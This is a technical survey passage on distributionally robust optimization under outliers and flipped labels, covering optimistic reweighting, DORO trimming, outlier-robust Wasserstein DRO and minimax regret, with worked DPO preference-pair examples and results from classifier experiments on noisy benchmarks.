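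An optimistic objective can also correct the data instead of reweighting them. Suppose a regression may change each recorded outcome, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of change. If an error $r$ satisfies $|r| \le \lambda/2$, the best choice is to make no correction, and the loss stays at $r^2$. Larger errors are reduced to $\lambda/2$ in size, and the loss including the penalty is $\lambda|r| - \lambda^2/4$, which grows only linearly. This is Huber's loss, a standard tool of robust statistics since 1964. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (Okuno, 2024) extends this equivalence to nonlinear models. It also finds in simulations that optimism and pessimism have roughly opposite effects. Optimism reduces the bias that outliers cause, while pessimism makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

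For preference pairs, the optimistic counterpart of the KL adversary gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$ instead of $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. This is the favourable reweighting behind Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for flipped labels. At $\tau = 1$ the weight is $\sigma(m_i)$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and the objective becomes

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma(m_i)\Big).$$

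The KL adversary at the same temperature turned DPO's loss into AdaBoost's exponential loss. The optimist turns it into a loss to which each pair contributes $1 - \sigma(m_i)$, which never exceeds 1 however wrong the model is. This loss isn't convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem on convex losses doesn't apply.

In the dataset of 100 pairs from the previous section, switching from average-loss training to the optimistic objective at $\tau = 1$ cuts the flipped pairs' share of the pull on the model from 36% to 9%, but the minority's share only from 25% to 20%. This is a good trade only because the minority has the better margin. If the margins were reversed, the minority would have 9% and the flipped pairs 20%.

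The optimistic problem is also harder to solve than DRO. The max in DRO usually preserves convexity, whereas the optimistic problem is typically non-convex, and Jiang and Xie show that it is NP-hard in general. Norton and colleagues therefore alternate between fitting the model and updating the optimistic corrections, which often gives reasonable solutions after a few rounds but may not find the best one.

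Researchers disagree about whether optimism should be called "robust". Chan and colleagues object that its defenders justify it by its resemblance to methods known to work, not from first principles. Blanchet and colleagues do give one direct result, for estimating a mean. When the clean data have light tails and $\mathcal{R}$ contains only distributions whose mean barely changes if a few points are deleted, the optimistic estimate has the best attainable dependence on the contamination, the dimension and the sample size. This result covers only the population that produced the clean data, so it gives no guarantee for users who differ from that population.

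### DORO: trim first, then take the worst case

Zhai and colleagues put an optimistic step in front of a pessimistic one. Their starting point is a contamination model that goes back to Huber:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,\tilde P.$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution, $\tilde P$ is an arbitrary distribution of outliers and $\varepsilon$ is their share. The model will later serve a subpopulation of $P$, such as a minority that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of it. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) uses the same contamination model for predicting the time until an event.

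A developer who knew $P$ could apply DRO to it directly. DORO instead considers every distribution $P'$ that could be the clean part of the data and uses the one with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$R(\theta) = \inf_{P'} \Big\{ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P')} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; z)] \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P' \text{ for some } \tilde P' \Big\}.$$

For a fixed model, removing the worst-fitted fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples always lowers the worst-case loss the most. The algorithm therefore computes the losses in a batch, sorts them, drops the highest fraction $\varepsilon$, computes the CVaR or chi-squared weights for the rest and takes a gradient step. It sorts again in every batch, so an example that it drops once can return when the model has changed.

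With $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$ and the whole dataset of 100 pairs as one batch, DORO drops the ten flipped pairs. CVaR then puts all its weight on the worst tenth of the remaining 90, which is nine pairs, all from the minority. Trimming completely fixes plain CVaR here, but the result depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$, as the table shows for $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Fraction dropped | Weight: flipped | Weight: minority | Weight: majority |
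|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If we swap the two margins, the minority pairs have the higher loss, so DORO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ drops them and gives all the weight to the flipped labels. Plain CVaR would have upweighted the minority pairs, as intended. Trimming assumes that outliers have higher loss than anything worth learning, and when this is false, DORO is worse than either average-loss training or DRO.

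Small batches make the results less clear-cut, as they did for plain CVaR. In batches of ten, DORO drops the worst pair and gives all the weight to the second worst. When the batches come from a large dataset with the original margins and proportions, that second pair has a flipped label in 26% of batches (down from 65% for plain CVaR), records a minority preference in 36% and a majority preference in 38%. Flipped pairs still get through because a quarter of the batches contain two or more of them. With DPO, all losses are equal at the start of training, so the sorting is arbitrary at first and becomes informative only once the model has learned something from poorly sorted pairs.

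Zhai and colleagues prove that minimising the DORO risk on contaminated data gives a model whose worst-case loss on the *clean* distribution is close to the lowest possible. Let $\sigma_{2k}^{2k}$ be a bound on the average of the loss raised to the power $2k$, so that a larger $k$ means thinner tails. The gap is then at most of order

$$\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{1 - \frac{1}{2k}} \;\text{ for CVaR} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{\frac12 - \frac{1}{2k}} \;\text{ for chi-squared (with } k > 1).$$

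Both exponents come from bounding how much a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples can contribute to the objective. By Hölder's inequality, they contribute at most $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{1-1/2k}$ to the average loss. CVaR is an average loss with weights of at most $1/\alpha$, so its bound has the same exponent. The chi-squared objective depends on the square root of the average squared loss, to which these examples contribute at most $\sigma_{2k}^2\,\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$. Taking the square root gives the chi-squared exponent. With $k = 2$, cutting the contamination from 10% to 1% shrinks the CVaR bound by a factor of 5.6 but the chi-squared bound by only 1.8.

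Zhai and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so no other algorithm can achieve better exponents. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of genuine examples can have losses as high as $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{-1/2k}$ without violating the tail assumption. An adversary can add outliers that look just like these examples, and no algorithm can then tell from the data whether such examples belong to the clean distribution, much as in the two worlds of the previous section.

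A further theorem bounds the loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean data. Up to constants, the group's average loss $L$ is at most

$$R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $R$ is the DORO risk with CVaR and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared loss on the clean data. This sounds like the protection for unknown groups that made DRO attractive. But a group of size $\alpha$ with an average loss of $L$ makes $\sigma$ at least $\sqrt{\alpha}\,L$, so the second term is at least $L\sqrt{\varepsilon/(\alpha(1-\varepsilon))}$. If DORO drops at least as many examples as the group contributes to the training data, this term alone is at least $L$. The inequality then holds however badly the group fares. In the 100-pair example the dropped fraction and the minority are the same size, so the bound allows for the outcome with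 swapped margins.

The user must choose $\alpha$, the size of the smallest group worth protecting, and $\varepsilon$, which must be at least the true share of outliers for the guarantees to apply. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ preserves the guarantees but puts small minorities at risk.

The theory also requires the bound on the tails to hold for every model that training could choose, although a bad model's losses can have much heavier tails than a good one's. The theorems describe the exact minimiser of the DORO risk, but nobody has proved that the batch algorithm finds it. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, the algorithm still did better than plain DRO and trained more stably.

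### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

DORO only removes and reweights examples, so it doesn't protect against users whose prompts differ slightly from every prompt in the data. A Wasserstein set does, because its adversary can move examples. But outliers cause a different problem for it, as *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) explains. The radius must be large enough for the set to include the true distribution, and the distance to that distribution includes how far each outlier must be moved back. If 1% of the examples lie 1,000 units away, the radius must be about 10, which also lets the adversary move every example by 10 units.

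Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore separate two kinds of perturbation between the true distribution $\mu$ and the observed one $\tilde\mu$. All examples may have moved a little, by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$. In addition, someone may have replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with anything at all. To measure the distance between two distributions, Nietert and colleagues first delete the fraction $\varepsilon$ that would be the most expensive to move, and then compute the ordinary Wasserstein distance between what remains. Call the result $W^\varepsilon$. The uncertainty set is

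$$\mathcal{U} = \{\nu \in \mathcal{G} : W^{\varepsilon}(\tilde\mu, \nu) \le \rho\}.$$

The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the distributions the user considers plausible, for instance those with variance at most 1 in every direction. Without this restriction, the adversary could use the free fraction $\varepsilon$ to place examples arbitrarily far away.

The guarantee follows from a short chain of inequalities. Write $\hat\ell$ for the loss of the model that minimises the worst case and $\ell_\star$ for that of the best model under $\mu$. Then

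$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell_\star] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[\ell_\star] + \text{Lip}(\ell_\star) \times \text{width}.$$

The first step holds because the set contains $\mu$, and the second because the chosen model has the lowest worst-case loss. In the last step, $\text{Lip}(\ell_\star)$ is the fastest rate at which the best model's loss can change as an example moves, and the width is how far $\mu$ can be from other members of the set. This rate has to be limited only for the best model, which is an advantage over DORO's theorem.

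For distributions with bounded variance in $d$ dimensions, the width is of order $\rho + \sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, and Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the general setting. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO has no such guarantee, since a few outliers can make its excess loss infinite even in simple regressions. But the bound loosens quickly as the dimension grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the term $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 10, and with much thinner (sub-Gaussian) tails its counterpart is still about 3. If the loss depends on the data only through a few linear features, the number of those features replaces $d$.

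Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, raise the more basic objection that the uncertainty set contains the clean distribution, but the adversary can pick another member. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the version that Nietert and colleagues solve in practice becomes exactly CVaR over the worst-fitted fraction $1-\varepsilon$. In the 100-pair example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversary therefore deletes ten well-fitted majority pairs and keeps all the flipped ones, whose share of the weight rises from 10% to 11%. This change is small, but in the wrong direction for a method meant to resist outliers. It doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits the damage without requiring the method to downweight any particular example.

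The class $\mathcal{G}$ is also poorly suited to handling flipped labels, because it is meant to exclude distant points. A linear reward model represents a preference pair as the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. Flipping the label reverses this vector but doesn't change its length, so a limit on the variance does little to exclude flipped pairs.

The user must choose $\rho$, $\varepsilon$ and $\mathcal{G}$. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* avoids a hard limit on the outliers by penalizing changes to the examples' weights with KL divergence. Deleting a tenth of the examples gives a KL divergence of $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11, however far away they lie. The user must still choose how heavily to penalize these changes relative to moving examples.

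### Separating contamination from shift

In Li and colleagues' model, an adversary first inspects a clean sample and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with arbitrary examples, which is a stronger form of contamination than DORO's random mixture. The shift comes later and starts from the clean distribution $P_0$, not the contaminated data. Li and colleagues propose two checks for any combined objective. Without a shift, it should reduce to ordinary learning with outliers, and without outliers, it should reduce to ordinary DRO. By their account, DORO's guarantees fail the first check, as does the set of distributions used by Nietert and colleagues.

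For the shift they use a Wasserstein set, because sets that reweight examples, such as CVaR's, can amplify the very outliers the method should resist. If the model is linear and the adversary may move features but not labels, the worst case has a simple form. For logistic loss with features $x$, label $y = \pm 1$ and coefficients $w$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})\big] + \rho\,\|w\|,$$

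with a norm that depends on how one measures the movement. Protection against shift has become a penalty on large coefficients, and no example receives extra weight.

The remaining task is to minimise an average over clean data using only contaminated data. Each step of the optimisation needs an average of the feature vectors, each multiplied by a number reflecting the loss's slope on that example. The slopes are bounded, but a few outliers with enormous features could still dominate an ordinary average. The algorithm therefore uses a robust estimate of the mean, which filters out points until the rest no longer spread unusually far in any direction. Li and colleagues show that the coefficients stay on the path of an idealised algorithm that uses only clean data and makes a small error at each step.

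The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs a number of examples proportional to $(d \log d)/\varepsilon$. Its objective value comes within

$$O\big(\sigma\,\zeta\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(\|w^*\| + \|w_0\|)\big)$$

of the optimum, where $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the features in any direction, $\zeta$ is the steepest slope of the loss (1 for logistic loss), $w^*$ is the optimal solution and $w_0$ the starting point. Unlike the bound of Nietert and colleagues, the error doesn't grow with the dimension for a given $\sigma$ and $w^*$.

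At the noise levels of preference data, the bound is still loose. The product $\sigma\|w^*\|$ is at least as large as the spread of the optimal model's margins. If that spread is 2 and a tenth of the labels are flipped, the permitted error is about $2 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.63, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. For comparison, a model that gives every pair a margin of 0 has a loss of only 0.69. Halving the bound requires cutting contamination to a quarter.

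The theorem's restrictions matter more than its constant. It covers linear models with convex loss, which in preference training means something like a linear reward model on fixed features, not a fully trained language model. For classification, it also holds the labels fixed under the shift. New users may therefore write different prompts, but they may not prefer the other response to the same prompt, which is what preference shift usually means. One can get around this by always subtracting the rejected response's features from the chosen one's and labelling every pair +1. A changed preference then reverses the difference vector $x$, which means the adversary must move it a distance of $2\|x\|$. The set now includes changed preferences, but this distance is smallest for pairs whose responses have similar features.

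The user must supply $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, and the algorithm also takes $\sigma$ and the distance from the starting point to the optimum as inputs.

### Minimax regret

Trimming doesn't suit every kind of noise. Where a group's labels contradict each other at random, no small set of examples is to blame, and the problem is that DRO compares groups by a loss that none of them can bring to zero. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract from each distribution's loss the lowest loss that any available model attains on it:

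$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta'; z)] \Big).$$

They show the difference with a small estimation problem. Under distribution $P_1$ the outcome is always 0.1. Under $P_2$ it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to predict the outcome under squared loss.

| Prediction | Loss on $P_1$ | Loss on $P_2$ | Regret on $P_1$ | Regret on $P_2$ |
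|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6, the row with the smallest worst-case loss (0.26 versus 0.29), but its worst-case regret is 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3, with a worst-case regret of 0.03. DRO loses a lot of accuracy on $P_1$ for a very small gain on $P_2$, where 0.25 of each loss is irreducible noise from a coin toss.

The same happens with preferences. In the two-worlds example, DRO over the two possible populations of later users gives a margin of 0, which minimizes the loss on the evenly split users but leaves a regret of 0.69 on the users who all prefer A. Minimax regret instead gives a margin at which the regret on each population is 0.22.

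Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which DRO is arguably the better choice. On two distributions, model A has losses of 0 and 1, model B has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has a loss of slightly over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. DRO selects C, which is almost as good as B on the first distribution and far better on the second. Minimax regret selects B, because regret on the first distribution is measured against A's loss of 0, which makes B's worst-case regret 0.5 and C's slightly higher. C's large advantage on the second distribution doesn't affect the choice. This can happen when very different models do best on different distributions, perhaps because some of them overfit.

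Overfitting also makes the attainable loss hard to estimate. Estimating it requires training the best model for every distribution in the set, which Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm does by repeatedly fitting reweighted data. They prove that with $n$ examples and weights of at most $B$, the worst-case regret exceeds the best possible by a term of order $B/\sqrt{n}$, provided the model class isn't too complex. But a large language model can memorise its training pairs, including flipped labels, which makes its attainable training loss near zero on every group. Regret computed from the training data then nearly equals the loss itself, and the method behaves like DRO. Held-out data avoid this only if each group has enough held-out examples to train a good model and measure its loss.

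For the same reason, regret helps little when the adversary can reweight single examples. Suppose it puts all its weight on the ten flipped pairs in the 100-pair dataset. A flexible model trained on only those pairs could fit them well, because they don't contradict one another. Their attainable loss is therefore close to zero, and subtracting it removes almost nothing. Regret corrects for noise only when each distribution in the set mixes the wrong labels with the right ones they contradict, so the user has to define sensible groups in advance. Even then, the subtraction treats a 20% minority within a group the same as a 20% error rate, so it gives the minority no separate protection.

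Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compare objectives for regression with several data sources. With squared loss, DRO favours the noisiest source, and if its noise is large enough, the robust model is that source's model. Minimax regret is unaffected by the noise, and its solution is the centre of the smallest circle around all the sources' models. But adding general prior knowledge about how the target population mixes the sources makes the problem NP-hard. Wang et al. propose subtracting the loss of a model that always predicts zero, which removes the noise from the objective and keeps the problem easy to solve.

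In Agarwal and Zhang's example, when the prediction can be any number, DRO predicts 0.5, the mean of the noisy distribution. Minimax regret predicts 0.3, halfway between the two distributions' means, and Wang and colleagues' method predicts 0.1, the mean closer to zero. Their shortcut of subtracting the loss of predicting zero doesn't carry over to DPO. The natural counterpart there is the reference model, whose loss is 0.69 on every pair whether or not the label is right, so subtracting it doesn't change the adversary's choice.

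## Experiments on classifiers with noisy labels

Researchers flip labels on purpose to test how reweighting treats mislabelled examples, because losses alone don't show which badly fitted examples are mislabelled. Most of these tests use image and text classifiers. The basic results date from 2021 to 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 supports some and challenges others.

### Deleting suspected errors and adding known ones

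Zhai and colleagues ran the simplest of these experiments on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases and measured its accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups (white, other, male and female). CVaR and chi-squared DRO both did worse than average-loss training, and their test accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes through the data. Both methods' training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. Zhai and colleagues suspected that outliers in the data were causing the problems.

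To check, they trained an ordinary network, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, and started again from scratch on the rest. After five rounds, 4,049 cases remained, and on these both versions of DRO became accurate and stable. Then they flipped 20% of the labels in this set. Average-loss training got only slightly worse, while both versions of DRO lost accuracy and became unstable again.

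The deletion step is weaker evidence than the flipping step. It removes a fifth of the data for having a high loss, but hard minority cases also have a high loss, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the step may miss some outliers and delete some good cases. Whether or not the deleted cases were errors, DRO then has fewer high-loss cases to concentrate on and behaves more like average-loss training. Accuracy on four broad groups also wouldn't reveal harm to a small minority. The flipping step avoids these problems because it adds errors and changes nothing else.

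Training instability caused much of the damage on COMPAS. When Zhai and colleagues kept the best model from each training run on the full dataset, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for average-loss training, 68.2% for CVaR and 67.3% for chi-squared DRO. DORO, their method of dropping the highest-loss examples before reweighting, reached 69.1% with CVaR and 69.2% with chi-squared weights. It worked best when it dropped 20% of every batch.

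### Larger datasets and the choice of model

Zhai and colleagues then ran experiments on two larger datasets without adding noise. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to flag toxic ones. Each has 16 overlapping groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | CelebA | CivilComments |
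|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 68.3 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, plain DRO beats average-loss training by at least 12 points, so any outliers in the photographs did not cancel its benefit. The differences on CivilComments are small compared with their 95% confidence intervals of ±1.5 to ±4.4 points. DORO made training on CelebA steadier, but still less steady than average-loss training. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one pass to the next was 21 points with CVaR, 17 with DORO and 9 with average-loss training.

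The best CelebA result came from DORO dropping 0.5% of each batch, which is two photographs out of 400. Dropping more eventually lowered worst-group accuracy, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data is noise. The smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the data, or between three and four photographs in an average batch. Dropping slightly too many photographs could therefore remove much of the group that most needed protection. Nobody inspected the dropped photographs to see whether they were outliers or members of that group.

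These figures also depend on information that DRO without group labels is supposed to do without. Zhai and colleagues saved many models during training and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels there. They repeated the choice on CelebA using average accuracy instead:

| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy |
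|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| CVaR with DORO, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| Chi-squared, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 63.4 | 20.7 |
| Chi-squared with DORO, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 65.4 | 22.1 |

Average-loss training now performs best, narrowly ahead of DORO with CVaR. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO risk didn't change that. Zhai and colleagues take this as a reason to look for better selection rules rather than as a judgment on DRO. But they also point out that, by Hu and colleagues' theorem, no rule can be provably better than average accuracy without some knowledge of the groups.

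Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) also chose their models without group labels in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, and found a similar pattern. With a larger network and four CelebA groups, worst-group accuracy was 36.0% with CVaR and 40.3% with average-loss training. DRO with a KL set reached 43.3%, but its gain over average-loss training was smaller than the variation between its runs.

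### Adversaries that must work from features

DORO leaves the adversary unrestricted but removes the highest-loss examples. Another option is to keep all the data and restrict the adversary, so that it computes each weight from the example's features rather than directly from its loss.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, and the adversary must compute its weight $w(x)$ from the input $x$ alone. Whether a label is wrong then has nothing to do with $x$, so the wrong labels' share of the total weight is

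$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{label wrong}\}]}{\mathbb{E}[w(x)]} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[w(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(x)]} = \varepsilon.$$

The adversary can move weight between kinds of inputs, but no choice of $w$ raises the share of label errors. However, this adversary is too weak for many of the groups people care about. For example, "waterbirds on land" combines an input feature with a label, so an adversary that receives only the picture can't raise the weight of this group without raising the weight of every bird on land. In practice, the methods therefore also give the adversary the recorded label, and rely on it being too simple or too slow to identify the wrong labels.

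The adversary in Michel and colleagues' method is a second neural network, usually of the same design as the classifier. It takes the input and the label and outputs a weight. Both networks train at the same time, the classifier to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it. A KL penalty discourages extreme weights.

Michel and colleagues tested the effect of noise on BiasedSST, a set of sentences from film reviews in which an irrelevant opening word, "so", predicts the sentiment in about 95% of cases. Without added noise, average-loss training learned the shortcut and got 2% of the worst group right, while KL DRO got 28% and the parametric adversary 51%. They then replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. When 10% of the labels were replaced, the average accuracy of the unrestricted methods (CVaR, chi-squared and KL) fell from about 85% to 65%, while the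 parametric method lost about 5 points.

At 50% label noise, every method performed at chance, including the parametric one. How bad this result is depends on how the labels were randomized. If the random draw could return the original label, three quarters of the labels were still correct, and a good method should have beaten chance. If the draw always changed the label, only half the labels were correct, and there was nothing left to learn.

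The unrestricted methods fell towards 50% accuracy within every group, which is more than the lost confidence that a mild KL adversary causes. The size of the uncertainty set can explain it, at least for KL. Michel and colleagues used a KL set of radius 1 in this test. To put half of the total weight on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the adversary needs a divergence of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big),$$

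which is 0.83 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 0.51 when 10% are. Both are within the radius. Once the wrong labels can hold half of the weight, the lowest worst-case loss is at a margin of 0, where the classifier has no opinion. At radius 1 this happens with any error rate above about 3.5%. A fixed price for reweighting, as in the earlier formula for the KL margin, only shrinks the margin, whereas a fixed limit can remove it altogether.

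Even without added noise, the two kinds of adversary concentrate on different sentences. One neglected group makes up 2.5% of the training data. Early in training, it accounted for 9% of the highest-loss tenth of the validation data and 26% of the tenth that the parametric adversary weighted most. Many of the other high-loss sentences were hard to judge, such as a description of "an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss" that is labeled negative.

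A network as large as the classifier could presumably learn to pick out individual errors, so it isn't obvious why the parametric adversary avoids the noise. Michel and colleagues suspected that it isn't trained for long enough to find them. In a small artificial problem, they let the adversary take several training steps for each step of the classifier. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell further with larger adversaries. So part of the protection comes from not fully solving the adversary's optimisation problem, and a better optimiser could remove it.

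*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts the adversary more explicitly. It assumes that the neglected groups differ from the rest in something simple, such as the background of a picture. The adversary computes a weight from the label and the classifier's last-layer features, using either a linear function with small coefficients or a small network that can pass on only limited information. Randomly mislabelled pictures have no short description in terms of background or lighting, so such an adversary shouldn't be able to select them.

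*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* mainly compares its restricted adversary with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains one model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. Without added noise, the two were about equal. Worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds bird photographs was 86.6% for JTT and 86.3% for the restricted adversary, against 75.5% for CVaR and 71.0% for average-loss training. With random label noise added to Waterbirds and CelebA, the restricted adversary did clearly better than JTT and CVaR on both datasets.

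The most direct evidence comes from artificial data, where one can plot the points each method upweights. JTT put its extra weight mainly on points with flipped labels, while the restricted adversary put it only on the minority. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the evidence is a count of how many of the most heavily weighted 10% of examples belong to minority groups. The restricted adversary had the largest share of minority examples, and loosening the restriction brought that share close to CVaR's.

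Like DORO, the method still benefits from using group labels to choose its settings. When tuned on average accuracy alone, it reached 52% to 56% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 42% for JTT and 34% for CVaR. Tuning with group labels for a tenth of the minority validation examples raised both the method and JTT to about 80%.

### Errors that a simple adversary can find

The restriction on the adversary fails if a simple feature predicts which labels are wrong, as when annotators misread dark photographs. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that an adversary able to separate the mislabelled points will presumably raise their weight and cause the classifier to memorise them.

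Random errors can cause trouble too once the adversary sees the label. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. After 10% of all labels are flipped at random, about 400 pictures on land have the label "waterbird". Around 50 of them show waterbirds and the other 350 are mislabelled landbirds, so 87% of the labels in this group are wrong. An adversary that sees only background and label will find this group, because it is the neglected group the adversary is supposed to find.

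The harm depends on how far the weights can rise. With 10% of labels flipped, there are nine correctly labeled landbirds on land for every mislabeled one. If the classifier treats these pictures alike, the adversary can multiply the weight of the suspicious set by almost nine before the flipped labels outweigh the correct ones. With 30% flipped, a multiplier above about 2.3 is enough.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests, among other methods, AFR, which retrains a classifier's last layer with extra weight on poorly predicted examples. AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% without noise to 52.9% with 30% noise, which is close to chance. Group DRO, which defines its groups by the background and the recorded label, fell by about as much. The older finding about loss-based weights therefore still holds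 for AFR, which came after DORO and JTT.

The same work tests a method that corrects suspicious labels using the labels of similar examples. This method was more robust than the loss-based methods to evenly spread noise. But it can become unreliable when the errors are concentrated in the minority groups, because the similar examples may then be mislabelled too.

### A test in which DRO survived the noise

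Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method, CreDRO, trains several classifiers, each on a different fraction of the highest-loss examples in every batch, and measures uncertainty by how much the classifiers disagree. The noise test used five classifiers. The most pessimistic trained on the highest-loss half of each batch, and the least pessimistic trained on the whole batch.

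They tested CreDRO, a method for training ensembles, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed 10% or 20% of the training labels, spreading the errors evenly over the classes. As a control, they trained an ensemble that upweights examples at random. The main score measures how well an ensemble's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 test pictures from other kinds of pictures, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With 20% noise, CreDRO scored 88.9 and the control 83.8 when the other pictures were photographs of house numbers. CreDRO also scored higher than the control on the other four sets of pictures.

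Accuracy supports the same conclusion and is easier to compare with the earlier experiments. With 20% noise, the classifier trained on the worst half of each batch got 85.4% of the clean test pictures right, while the one trained on whole batches got 83.8%. Members of an ordinary ensemble scored between 84.1% and 84.6%. Concentrating on high-loss examples helped by about one percentage point, in the same situation where it had ruined DRO on COMPAS and BiasedSST.

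Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the loss on a mislabelled example fluctuates between high and low during training, whereas the loss on an example from an under-represented group stays high throughout. Mislabelled examples would then be unlikely to dominate the selection for long.

The earlier evidence fits this poorly. In Dietterich's boosting experiment, mislabelled examples soon held half of the total weight, and in the artificial data of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* they received most of JTT's extra weight. The loss on a mislabelled example also tends to stay high until the classifier memorises it. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) treats high loss as a sign of a wrong label and therefore uses favourable reweighting.

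CreDRO's result doesn't need the explanation, because its selection is mild. An example in the worst half gets at most twice its usual weight. Even if that half contained every wrong label, their share would rise only from 20% to 40%. These would be spread over nine wrong classes, so each would have about 4% of the labels, against 60% for the correct class. In a task with two classes, all the errors favor the same wrong answer, so a 40% share is much more dangerous. On BiasedSST, the KL adversary could raise the share above 50%.

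The random control doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the classifiers learned more from the high-loss examples than from a random half, which can be true even if many of the high-loss examples were mislabelled. Wang and colleagues added the errors themselves, so they could have counted how many ended up in the selected half at each stage of training, but they don't report this. CIFAR-10 also has no neglected groups, so it can't be used to test the other part of their claim, that minority examples keep a high loss throughout training.

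Other work suggests that moderate weights are less risky. Kumar and colleagues use KL weights but cap them, mainly to guard against accidental outliers. On unaltered benchmarks, their method beat standard training by 1.0 point on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and by 1.9 points on a collection of language tasks. They say the cap makes a considerable difference. They also object that DORO's trimming wastes data because it is designed for an adversary who can corrupt examples, whereas most noise in real datasets is accidental.

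### Reweighting toward trusted examples

A method that has some reliably labelled data doesn't have to weight examples by their own loss. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) starts with a carefully labelled target set in which the groups are known. It estimates how training on each of the other examples would affect the model's loss on that set, and gives more weight to those that would reduce it. A mislabelled minority example may have the same loss as a correctly labelled one, but training on it tends to make the model worse on target-set examples from the same group.

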